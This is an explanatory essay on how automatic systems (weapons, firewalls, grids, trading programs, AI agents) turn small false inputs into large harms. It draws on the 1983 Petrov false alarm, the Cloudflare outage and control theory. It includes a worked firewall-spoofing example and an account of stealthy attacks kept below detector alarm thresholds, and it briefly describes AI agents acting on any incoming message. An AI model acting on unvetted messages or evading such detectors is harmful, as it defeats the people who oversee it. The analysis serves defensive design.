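# How automatic systems that react without deliberation amplify false inputs

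## What does it mean for a system to react mechanically?

Many automatic systems act as soon as an input meets a set condition. A car brakes when its camera detects an obstacle, a trading program sells when a price falls below a limit, and a firewall (software that filters network traffic) blocks an address that sends too many requests. Such a reaction is mechanical if a fixed rule or a mapping learned in training determines the action, and nothing first checks whether the input is plausible or the action is wise. In deliberation, someone or something weighs the input against other evidence before acting, and may decide not to act.

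Mechanical reactions work well when their inputs are true. A false input is a reading, message or event record that misstates the world, by accident or by design. It triggers the same action as a true one, so anyone who can produce it may cause harm out of proportion to their effort, because the system carries out the harmful action. The problem arises in markets, vehicles, aircraft, computer networks, power grids and weapons, and in AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can send messages, run code or spend money on their own. The harm depends largely on how much the system can do before anyone stops it.

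### Simple machines, clever machines and people

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) wrote that people usually choose words for these systems according to how complex they are. They tend to use "automatic" for simple devices with a threshold and a reflexive response, such as toasters, mines and old thermostats. They use "automated" for more complex rule-based systems, and sometimes reserve "autonomous" for systems that learn. Scharre added that a system's complexity does not determine how much control humans have over it, since a very simple device can run unsupervised while a sophisticated one may wait for approval at every step.

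Both simple and complex systems can react mechanically. A firewall rule is a simple example. A neural network (a program that learns to classify from large sets of examples) may need millions of calculations to label a camera image "pedestrian", but if the label goes straight to the brakes, the car reacts to it as a mine reacts to pressure. An AI agent that starts work on every new message is a less obvious example. It may reason at length about how to carry out a request. But if it never considers whether the message is genuine, or cannot decide not to act on it, the message's arrival is a trigger, the condition that sets off the action. The agent is then reacting mechanically, however intelligent the work that follows.

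One can test whether a system reacts mechanically by holding the triggering input fixed and changing everything else a sensible observer would care about. If a firewall blocks an address whether it belongs to an attacker or to the company's own payroll provider, its reaction is mechanical. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a rule that requires two independent sensors to agree contains a small amount of deliberation. The designer did that deliberation in advance, and it covers only the failures the designer foresaw.

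High confidence cannot replace that step. Scharre describes an experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave image-classifying networks images that people see as static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A classifier produces its confidence figure through the same mapping as its label, so the figure is not an independent check on the label.

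People can react mechanically too. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. One of about thirty centres followed the order and put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes the episode in his working paper *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

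### The false alarm of September 1983

A better-known Soviet case shows the deliberation in more detail. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the satellites that watched American missile fields. The Soviet military had formally accepted the system for service only in December 1982. A computer algorithm processed the satellite data and raised the alarms. That night it reported one missile launch and then four more, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

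By Petrov's account, the protocol tied the decision to the computer readouts, which left him little discretion. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but they counted only as a support service. However, no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which according to Podvig did not confirm a launch. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. He was not sure of this at the time, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

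Sunlight probably caused the false alarm, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles, lay on the line between it and the sun. The designers had chosen a grazing view of the missile fields so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the autumnal equinox high clouds could reflect enough infrared light into the sensors to look like missile exhaust. Forden and colleagues offer this as an informed guess. It fits the finding of the Soviet commission that investigated the alarm, which reportedly blamed software that misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. It would also explain why, the following year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite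 in a different orbit to watching the same fields from a second angle.

A bright enough infrared signal, then, triggered the alarm. Petrov considered evidence that the alarm did not depend on. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that he had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and an attack with five made no sense to him. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. Neither radar nor the visual check had confirmed an attack, and he knew that the new system was unproven.

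Elementary probability explains why such facts carry so much weight. The odds on an attack after an alarm are

odds before the alarm × P(this alarm if there is an attack) / P(this alarm if there is none).

The odds of a surprise attack were low before the alarm. A five-missile attack would have been odd, which lowered the chance of this alarm if an attack was under way, and the system's doubtful reliability raised the chance of a false one. To take invented numbers, if the odds of an attack were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, and the alarm was a hundred times likelier with an attack than without one, the odds afterwards were still only 1 to 100. Petrov did not calculate this way; Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes him as trusting a "gut feeling". But a rule that acts on the alarm alone cannot take into account how unlikely an attack was beforehand.

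More checks on the same signal might not have helped. Petrov told the BBC that after the system identified a target, the target had to pass 28 or 29 "security levels". The false launches had passed them all, and the strength and clarity of the alert made him more suspicious.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, concludes in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020) that an autonomous system given the same inputs as Petrov would have fired. Scharre's more careful answer is that such a system would have done "Whatever it was programmed to do." This answer is better because a program that required radar confirmation would have held back on this occasion. Unlike Petrov, however, the program's designers would have had to anticipate the need for confirmation.

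Sources disagree about how much Petrov's judgement averted. The BBC account describes retaliation as "almost certain" in the climate of 1983. Podvig disagrees, and his case is stronger because it rests on how Soviet command procedures worked. The first alarm went up the chain of command automatically and apparently reached the General Staff. Podvig wrote for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that at least three command layers above Petrov would have assessed it, and that Soviet planning called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. On the alarm alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes the forces able to receive a launch order. Podvig considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely", though he also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. If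 he is right, Petrov was the first of several people who could deliberate before a launch.

The episode is also a single case, and the false alarm came from sunlight, not an enemy. Someone who wanted to provoke a Soviet response would have had every reason to imitate a raid of hundreds of missiles, and Petrov's best argument would then have failed. Petrov could also doubt the alarm easily because Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable, an advantage that a deceiver might not have left him.

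### Breaking in, spoofing and behavioural hacking

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of deliberate attack on automatic systems. In one, the attacker breaks into a system and changes its behaviour from the inside. In 2015, for example, two hackers revealed software flaws that let them take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. In another, called spoofing, the attacker leaves the software unchanged but sends a false input that the system treats as real, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that leads a vehicle off course.

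Behavioural hacking is Scharre's term for exploiting a system's predictable reactions without breaking into it. The attacker's input can be forged or true. For example, a pedestrian who knows that a driverless car always stops for people can hold it in place by standing in front of it, even though the car's sensors are accurate and its software works as designed. Repairing a flaw keeps out intruders who would exploit it, and proof of origin makes a signal harder to forge, but neither measure helps against someone who uses real events to trigger a working system's reactions.

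Scharre argues that people resist such manipulation better because they can ignore an order that makes no sense. A soldier who sees that his target coordinates are those of his own base can dismiss them as an error. But this resistance has limits. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft even with people in the loop.

An attacker can make a trained classifier err by crafting a false input called an adversarial example. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, gives two standard illustrations: small changes to an image's pixels led a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape could make an autonomous vehicle speed through a stop sign. Such changes may look like random noise, but the attacker has to calculate them carefully. Danks notes that they usually do not fool people, so a person who checks the classifier's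 output can often catch the error if they can see the original input, as Petrov's crew could with the satellite picture. He considers human checking a limited remedy, partly because some newer systems process data on the sensor itself and may not keep the image a human would need. He worries most that people will base military decisions on a picture of events that deceived classifiers have distorted, and will be unable to recognise the distortion. The demonstrations he cites date from 2015 to 2018, so they do not establish how often current classifiers fail.

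### Why build systems that do not deliberate

The most pressing reason to let a system react without deliberation is speed. Sharkey, a critic of automated weapons, accepts that some defences must detect, evaluate and answer a threat within seconds. His examples are the Phalanx gun, which protects American warships against anti-ship missiles, Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the German Mantis gun, which shoots down mortar shells. Citing a century of psychological research, he also holds that people who take less than about a minute to think overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. Together, these claims imply that people have no time to deliberate between detecting such a missile and firing at it, because the pause would be fatal. Petrov had more time. Forden and colleagues put the warning from Soviet ground radars at up to 15 minutes, and the satellites were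 meant to extend it to perhaps 30.

Hurried deliberation can be worse than none. Scharre compares defence against a mass of incoming missiles to fast chess. He wrote in 2016 that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer and may introduce mistakes.

A second reason is the volume of data. Danks doubts that people could ever process the worldwide stream of military sensor data unaided. On a smaller scale, a firewall's operator cannot read every packet before it passes.

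A fixed rule is also consistent. It gives the same answer to the same input at any hour, while people tire, panic and differ from one another. Scharre credits autopilots with making air travel safer and contrasts them with human drivers, who were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when he wrote. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites were particularly proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the data. That pride looks misplaced after 1983, but Petrov's own account gives it some support, because it suggests that the human safeguard depended on who was on duty, which an engineer would not choose. He told the BBC that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm, and that his superiors "were lucky it was me on shift that night".

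These reasons still leave room for deliberation before the input arrives. In Sharkey's examples, people switch on the defensive guns and interceptors in an emergency, and the weapons cover a limited area and do not target human beings. A warship's crew can take its time deciding whether to activate the gun. Once activated, the gun fires at anything that meets its firing condition, even if it is not a missile.

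## How does a small false input become a large harm?

A false radar track that makes a warship's defensive gun fire may take its sender very little effort, because the gun is already loaded and its designers have already set the rule for when it fires. Seven mechanisms explain most of how a small false input becomes a large harm: thresholds, authority, latching, repetition, identical copies, feedback and tight coupling. They usually work together, and they work the same way in accidents as in attacks.

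### Thresholds and authority

A threshold turns a smoothly varying quantity into a yes or a no. On 18 November 2025, a threshold disabled much of Cloudflare, whose network relays and protects traffic for many websites. Its servers regularly loaded a file of "features", traits that help software tell human visitors from automated ones. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. According to the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025), the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200 and exceeded a fixed limit in the software, which then crashed. Willison (2025) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that the file only doubled in size, but in both accounts it exceeded the limit. If the file had stayed just under the limit, the duplicates might have had no effect on anyone.

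When a system acts only above a threshold, a tiny addition can trigger the full response if the input is already just below that threshold. The same addition does nothing when the input is far below it, so thresholds suppress many small errors and magnify a few. An attacker benefits from knowing the threshold, or from waiting until ordinary activity has almost reached it. Some rules count events instead of measuring a quantity. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, warns electricity companies about a "3 strikes you're out" approach in the equipment that protects data centres from voltage disturbances. Under such a rule, the third disturbance can have a large effect even if it is no bigger than the first two.

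Once the input crosses the threshold, the force of the action depends on the system's authority, meaning how much it may do on its own. Scharre's study of autonomous weapons isolates this factor by comparing radar-attacking weapons that differ in authority but could share the same sensor and targeting algorithm. In each weapon, the algorithm could mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

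The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and searches a narrow area around a target that a person has chosen, so a targeting error matters only if the wrong object lies inside that area. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide region looking for radars, stays in the air for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a wrong target, though it can destroy only one. A fully autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, might roam for 8 to 24 hours with several missiles and keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out. If the drone had to radio a person for approval before each shot, it would probably fire only one missile in error.

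Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do before a person can correct it. For weapons, this depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast engagements happen, how much ammunition the weapon has, how far it can reach, and how much time passes between failure and correction. None of these factors depends on how much effort went into the false input.

### Actions that last and actions that repeat

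Latching keeps a decision in force after the input that caused it has gone. Designers often want this, since an intruder who pauses for a moment should not get back in at once. But it also lets a brief false input have a long effect.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an automatic action unintentionally continued after its cause had ended. Scharre describes the accident, drawing on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Rising pressure in the reactor opened an automatic relief valve, as the designers intended. The valve should have closed when the pressure returned to normal, but it stuck open, and a third of the water in the core escaped. Its indicator light had also failed, so the operators did not discover that the valve was open until two hours and twenty minutes into the accident.

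Other actions end quickly but happen again whenever the trigger returns. Unlike a weapon, which eventually runs out of ammunition, a software rule can usually repeat its action using almost no resources. ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* (2025) explains that Cloudflare's servers loaded a fresh copy of the feature file every five minutes, so a server that recovered could fail again at the next refresh if the file was still bad. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). Converge Digest reports that engineers restored an earlier version of the file and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, which left time for 38 refreshes.

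The harm depends heavily on the time to correction, which runs from the first wrong action until someone or something stops it and includes the time people need to notice and understand the problem. The Three Mile Island control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not know which instruments to trust. Speed can make supervision useless even when the controls work. Scharre gives the example of a passenger in a driverless car in dense motorway traffic, who could in principle grab the wheel but has not been watching the road. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military autonomy, similarly argues that weapons systems act too fast for human supervisors, who end up approving whatever the system proposes. That is a general judgement about battlefield conditions, and the time available differs greatly between systems.

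### Identical copies

The same program can run on thousands of machines, and an input that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the rest to fail too. Cloudflare sent its faulty file to every machine in its network. Scharre argues that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in all others of its type, and that a military should therefore add up the damage they could all do if they failed together.

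Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, battery systems that take over immediately when grid voltage is disturbed. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a single 230-kilovolt transmission line, many data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power together. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that the grid lost roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Its frequency rose sharply because generators were producing more power than customers were using.

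PJM, the regional grid operator, described this as its largest event of the kind, after two of about 1,500 megawatts each in July 2024 and February 2025. Grid operators had not anticipated the July 2024 event, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, asked the data centres' owners what had happened. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that NERC found the data centres had disconnected themselves. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned that faults the grid's protection clears normally could cause large losses of this type.

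Each data centre's settings made sense in isolation. Power Magazine explains that switching to batteries costs the owner almost nothing, while cutting off a rack of computers is very expensive, so owners set their thresholds cautiously. The industry then copied its reference designs from site to site, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". NS Energy notes that the power supplies still differ in type and design, so machines can fail together without being identical, as long as the same condition triggers them.

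The disturbances in these cases were real, not forged. The events are evidence that many separate machines can react at once to one small event, but not of how easily an attacker could cause such a reaction. The harm was also limited. In July 2026 PJM brought supply and demand back within its permitted limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30.

### Feedback and tight coupling

Feedback occurs when an action creates more of its own trigger. Suppose many trading programs sell a share whenever its price falls. An attacker's false report lowers the price a little, the programs sell, and their sales lower the price further, which sets off more sales. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after the first step, because the programs are then reacting to real drops in the price.

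Tight coupling spreads a failure from one part of a system to others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which each part is closely linked to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest. Loosely coupled systems have fewer or weaker links and can absorb a failure. Converge Digest reports that when Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, it also disrupted the company's services for screening visitors, storing data and controlling access, along with the login to the dashboard where customers manage their sites.

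At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Automatic safety devices then stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps, but someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, so no water flowed. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck. In Scharre's account, all this took 13 seconds. Nobody could have understood the sequence in that time, let alone interrupted it.

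### A first estimate of the harm

Several of these mechanisms fit into a simple estimate:

harm = copies × actions per hour × time to correction × harm per action

"Copies" means the number of machines that react to the false input, and the time to correction is measured in hours. The harm per action depends largely on authority and on latching, because an action that lasts longer does more damage. Doubling any factor doubles the result. Scharre lists similar quantities among the things that determine damage potential, though he gives no such formula. A weapon's ammunition limits its total number of actions.

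The estimate fails when the first action is irreversible. If the time to correction is close to zero, the formula gives almost no harm, but a missile already launched will still hit something. In such systems, every copy that reacts does at least the harm of one action, however quickly someone intervenes.

Simple multiplication can also mislead when many actions happen at once. If a thousand data centres of three megawatts each disconnect on different days, the effect on the grid may be small, but losing all 3,000 megawatts at the same moment could seriously disrupt it. The estimate also assumes a steady rate of action, but feedback changes the rate.

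Feedback needs its own calculation. Let *u* be the size of the original disturbance and *g* the loop gain, the factor by which the disturbance grows or shrinks on each pass round the loop. The first pass adds *gu*, the next adds *g*²*u*, and so on. If *g* lies between 0 and 1, the additions shrink and their sum is finite:

total effect = *u* + *gu* + *g*²*u* + … = *u* / (1 − *g*)

In the falling share price example, if each fall of 1% causes sales that lower the price by another 0.5% of its original level, then the loop gain *g* is 0.5, and a false report that lowers the price by 1% ends up lowering it by 2%. At a gain of 0.9 the total fall is ten times the original one, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. A small change in how strongly the programs react can therefore double the damage if the gain is already high. Someone who has only seen the system at a gain of 0.5 would have little warning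 of this.

At a gain of exactly 1, every pass adds as much as the original disturbance, and the total grows without bound. Above 1, each pass adds more than the last. In practice the growth ends when the sellers run out of shares, buyers step in, or someone halts trading. Stopping the loop early keeps the total smaller at any gain. After nine passes, the total is about 6.5 times the original disturbance at a gain of 0.9, 10 times at 1, and 16 times at 1.1.

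The formula assumes that the gain stays constant, which is rarely certain in real systems. The gain may fall as the affected parts have fewer actions left to take, or rise as safety margins disappear. It is also hard to measure in a working system.

### An invented example: blocking addresses

Consider a company whose firewall blocks any internet address for 24 hours after receiving five suspicious packets from it. (A packet is a small unit of network data that carries its sender's address.) Assume that an attacker can send packets with someone else's address on them and knows the addresses of 10,000 of the company's customers. Forging five packets for each customer takes

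10,000 × 5 = 50,000 packets,

and the firewall then shuts out every one of those customers for a day:

10,000 × 24 hours = 240,000 customer-hours of lost service.

The company's customers have lost almost five hours for each packet, though only four packets per address would have had no effect. The attacker has not broken into anything, and the firewall has followed its rule exactly.

The estimate above gives the same figure if the packets arrive over one hour, so that one firewall performs 10,000 blocks in that hour and each block shuts out one customer for 24 hours. Most of the harm comes from latching, since the blocks stay in place after the forged traffic stops. If an operator lifted every block two hours after the attack began, the average customer would be shut out for an hour and a half, and the loss would fall to about 15,000 customer-hours.

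If the firewall instead blocks each address for only ten minutes, the same 50,000 packets lock customers out for a total of about 1,700 hours, an average of two minutes per packet. To keep all the customers out for the whole day, the attacker must trigger each block 144 times, which takes 7.2 million packets.

That is 144 times the effort for the same harm, but an ordinary computer can still do it, since 7.2 million packets over a day is about 83 per second. The shorter block helps partly because the attacker has to stay active all day, which gives the company longer to notice the traffic and find its source. It also lets real intruders back in after ten minutes, which is one of the drawbacks to consider when choosing a remedy.

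Feedback could undo the improvement. Many programs automatically try again when a connection fails. If the firewall counted those attempts as suspicious packets, each blocked customer's computer would renew the block every ten minutes. The attacker would again need only 50,000 packets to shut everyone out for the day, or longer. The firewall's records would make the customers look like the source of the problem.

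These numbers are invented, and the example assumes a worst-case firewall that checks only the address and the count. Attackers have used forged addresses to turn real protective systems against legitimate users, but how often they do this and how well it works are empirical questions.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory of accidents is the best-known account of how small failures grow into large ones. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that it began with his 1979 position paper on Three Mile Island. He defines a "normal accident" as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way that nobody expected, and tight coupling turns them into a cascade. He calls the potential for such unexpected interactions "interactive complexity". Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may still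 be rare.

A leaking seal, a closed valve, a valve that stuck open and a broken indicator light, each a minor problem, combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. A second indicator would have shown the operators that the emergency valve was closed, but a repair tag for another system covered it, and they took eight minutes to find out. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong, though Scharre argues that they could not have known better.

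In *Normal Accidents*, the book that grew out of this work, Perrow also argues that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose in 1966. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should perhaps not build systems of this kind if they could cause a catastrophe. He preferred modular designs, in which a failure in one part does not spread to the others.

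Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's analysis but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he treats redundancy, the duplication of safety devices, as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Other researchers had cited it as proof that a good organisation can run a complex, tightly coupled system safely. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled.

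This criticism seems right as far as it goes, and Perrow's own praise of modules supports it. Even so, the theory can be hard to apply to a particular disaster, because whether an accident counts as "normal" can depend on facts about the management that emerge only later. Scharre uses the 2011 meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan to illustrate normal accidents. An earthquake cut off the plant's power supply, and the tsunami that followed swamped 12 of its 13 backup generators. Perrow (2011) also mentioned Fukushima when he wrote about unpredictable, cascading disasters. A year later he said it was not a normal accident, because the plant's operator had since admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

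For false inputs, coupling matters more than complexity. The firewall in the invented example has one simple rule and no surprising interactions, yet 50,000 packets cause 240,000 customer-hours of harm. In what Perrow calls a normal accident, nobody foresees how the failures will combine, but an attacker must foresee a mechanical reaction to exploit it. A simple, predictable system may therefore be easier to exploit than a complex one. Simplifying a system reduces normal accidents but does not by itself prevent such attacks.

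### Why accident statistics mislead

Perrow's definition assumes that everyone is trying to be safe. Scharre points out that this holds for a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant in ordinary operation but not for a weapon, which has to work against an enemy who wants it to fail. The assumption also fails for a firewall or a trading program that strangers can reach. When someone may be trying to make a system fail, a record of past accidents reveals little about the danger.

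Suppose that random noise falsely triggers a system once in 30 years, and that each false trigger costs $3 million. The average loss is $100,000 a year, which the owner may reasonably accept. If someone learns to forge the trigger for $1,000, the rate of accidental triggers no longer matters, because the attacker can cause the loss tomorrow and again the day after. The relevant figure is now the ratio of the harm to the attacker's cost per trigger, in this case 3,000 to 1.

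An attack also undermines calculations of how reliable several safeguards are together. If three checks each miss a false input once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same one once in a billion times. An attacker who understands the checks can design an input that passes all of them, so these probabilities no longer apply. Even without an attacker, the errors may not be independent. At Fukushima, the earthquake and its tsunami disabled both the external power and almost all the backup generators, in what engineers call a common-mode failure.

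Accident rates are hard to estimate even when nobody interferes. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Scharre also warns that a low error rate can mislead if the system has many chances to fail. Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 could have meant hundreds shot down.

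Comparing the harm with the attacker's effort also has limits. The attacker risks getting caught, and a defender may fix the weakness after the first attack, so the attacker may not be able to cause the harm on demand. Some triggers are hard to reach: disturbing the voltage on a transmission line, for example, is much harder than putting a false address on a packet. If nobody can forge a trigger without excessive effort or risk, the accident rate is again the right guide.

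### Do people fail more independently than machines?

Scharre's strongest argument for keeping people involved is that copies of a program can all make the same mistake in the same way, while thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to do so because "humans tend to be idiosyncratic". He accepts that people make mistakes too, and that one mistake can kill many.

Copies of a program can fail on a larger scale than equally accurate people because they share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance of misjudging a certain situation, independently of one another. On average ten will err, and the chance that even fifty will is negligible. If the operators are replaced by 1,000 copies of a program that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw exposed by that situation, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000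 do. An attacker who finds such a flaw can deliberately make every copy fail.

In the mid-1970s, only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed a mistaken alert order. This supports Scharre's view, because if every centre had run a copy of the same program, and that program obeyed such orders, all of them would have gone on alert.

However, human errors are not always independent, because people who share training, incentives or sources of information often make the same mistake. Some of the best evidence comes from Scharre's own study. The Army's investigation of the Patriot incidents criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community. Feynman found that NASA managers as a group rated the shuttle as far safer than the engineers did. Petrov's belief that his colleagues would have raised the alarm in 1983 also suggests that people can share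 an error.

Institutions can also go wrong together. Perrow notes that risk assessors, government agencies and prominent investors gave warnings for years before the 2008 financial crisis, and firms ignored them because they were making so much money. In a separate article on regulation, Perrow (2011) describes inspectors who saw what they were "predisposed to see". In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American workplace-safety agency then inspected the company's plant in West Virginia and found nothing wrong. Nine months later a similar leak there put about 135 people in hospital, and the agency found numerous violations on a second visit.

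Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges broader arguments that machines are unfit to use force because they lack human understanding or compassion. Scharre's point about clustered errors depends only on people's errors being less alike than those of copied software, not on machines lacking those qualities. How much less alike they are depends on how an organisation selects, trains and informs its people.

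On balance, the examples support a weaker version of Scharre's claim. People can share a mistaken belief as widely as machines can share a flaw, but they usually act on it more slowly and less uniformly, which leaves time for someone to object. People gave warnings for years before the 2008 crisis, though they failed to prevent it, whereas the data centres in Virginia left the grid together before anyone could have intervened. The advantage also depends on people having their own information, because a thousand operators who approve whatever the same program outputs will all repeat its mistakes.

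## How can the amplification be measured?

In the invented firewall example, customers lost almost five hours of service for each forged packet. This figure is the harm divided by the attacker's effort, and anyone who knows both can calculate it after an attack. Engineers can use control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback, to calculate other measures from a model of the system before any attack. Some of these measures also account for alarms, which the packet count leaves out.

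### The gain of a system

Control engineers often measure the size of a signal by its "energy", the sum of the squares of its values over time. The gain of a system that starts at rest is the largest ratio of output energy to input energy that any input can produce:

gain = largest possible value of (*y*₁² + *y*₂² + …) / (*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

where *u* is the input and *y* the output at each step. Many textbooks take the square root of this ratio, which compares amplitudes instead of energies.

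Imagine a water tank whose controller halves any error in the level every minute. A false command to the inlet valve adds *u* centimetres of water, so

next error = 0.5 × current error + *u*

A single false command of 1 cm produces errors of 1 cm, 0.5 cm, 0.25 cm and so on. The output energy is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3, or about 1.3 times the input energy. If the attacker repeats the command every minute, the error climbs towards 2 cm. Each minute then adds 1 unit of input energy and almost 4 units of output energy, so the ratio approaches 4 in a long attack. If the attacker instead alternates between adding and removing 1 cm, the ratio settles at only about 0.44, because the controller's corrections then work against each new command.

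No input can produce a ratio above 4, so the gain is 4. This is the square of the factor of 2 that a loop gain of 0.5 produced in the share price example. With a loop gain of 0.9, the gain would be 100.

A measure of amplification has to include how large a disturbance becomes before it dies away. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) considers attackers who tamper with the settings that a software agent sends to a controller. The tampered settings can pass a standard stability check and still cause a dangerous temporary overshoot. Suppose that two linked quantities each halve every minute, but the first also gains ten times the current value of the second. If the first starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first rises to 10 after one minute, stays there for another minute, then falls to 7.5, then 5, and eventually towards zero. If the first quantity were the pressure in a pipe that bursts at 8, the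 pipe would burst even though the system is stable.

### Damage that the alarm misses

Ordinary gain compares the damage with the size of the attacker's input. An attacker may not care how large that input is, as long as nobody notices it. *Strategic Stealthy Attacks* (Teixeira, Sandberg and Johansson, 2015) therefore compares the damage with the disturbance an attack causes in the alarm signal.

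Many industrial systems have a detector that predicts what the sensors should report and subtracts the prediction from what they do report. The difference is the alarm signal, and the detector raises an alarm if the signal's energy reaches a threshold. The output-to-output gain is

the largest possible ‖*y*ₚ‖² while ‖*y*ᵣ‖² ≤ 1

where ‖*y*ₚ‖² is the energy of the damage signal, which tracks how far the process strays from its target, and ‖*y*ᵣ‖² is the energy of the alarm signal. The threshold is set at 1 for convenience. Ordinary gain is the special case in which the alarm signal is the attacker's input itself, as *Efficiently Computing the Cyclic Output-to-Output Gain* (2025) points out.

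The water tank shows how this measure can become infinite. Suppose that the detector looks only at how much the level changes from one minute to the next, and raises an alarm when the squares of those changes add up to more than 1. A sudden rise of 2 cm has an energy of 4 and sets it off. But if the attacker raises the level by 0.1 cm a minute for 100 minutes, the alarm energy is only

100 × 0.1² = 1

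and the tank is 10 cm too full. With steps of 0.01 cm over 10,000 minutes, the error reaches 100 cm for the same alarm energy. The attacker can then hold the level there. Nothing changes from minute to minute, so the alarm signal is zero, while the damage energy keeps growing.

If the output-to-output gain is infinite, an attack can cause any amount of damage without reaching the alarm threshold, however low the operator sets it. The linear model ignores the fact that a real tank would eventually overflow. Teixeira and colleagues proved when the gain is infinite. The attacker must be able to bring the system into a state from which a steady or growing input leaves the alarm signal at zero while the damage signal still responds. Engineers call this hidden pattern an unstable zero. In the tank, the pattern is a constant error in the level, but in other systems the hidden input can grow exponentially.

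Even a poor second sensor can make the value finite. Suppose the detector also receives a faint reading of the level, equal to a tenth of the error. The alarm energy now includes 0.01 times the damage energy, so the damage energy can never be more than 100 times the alarm energy. Very slow attacks come close to this limit, so the output-to-output gain is 100. An attacker who stays below the threshold can now keep the level 1 cm too high for less than 100 minutes.

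A designer might prefer this measure to older ones because, according to *Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (2021), designing with it improves detection only at frequencies where an attack has a large impact. For the tank, that means watching for slow drifts rather than rapid ripples that do little damage.

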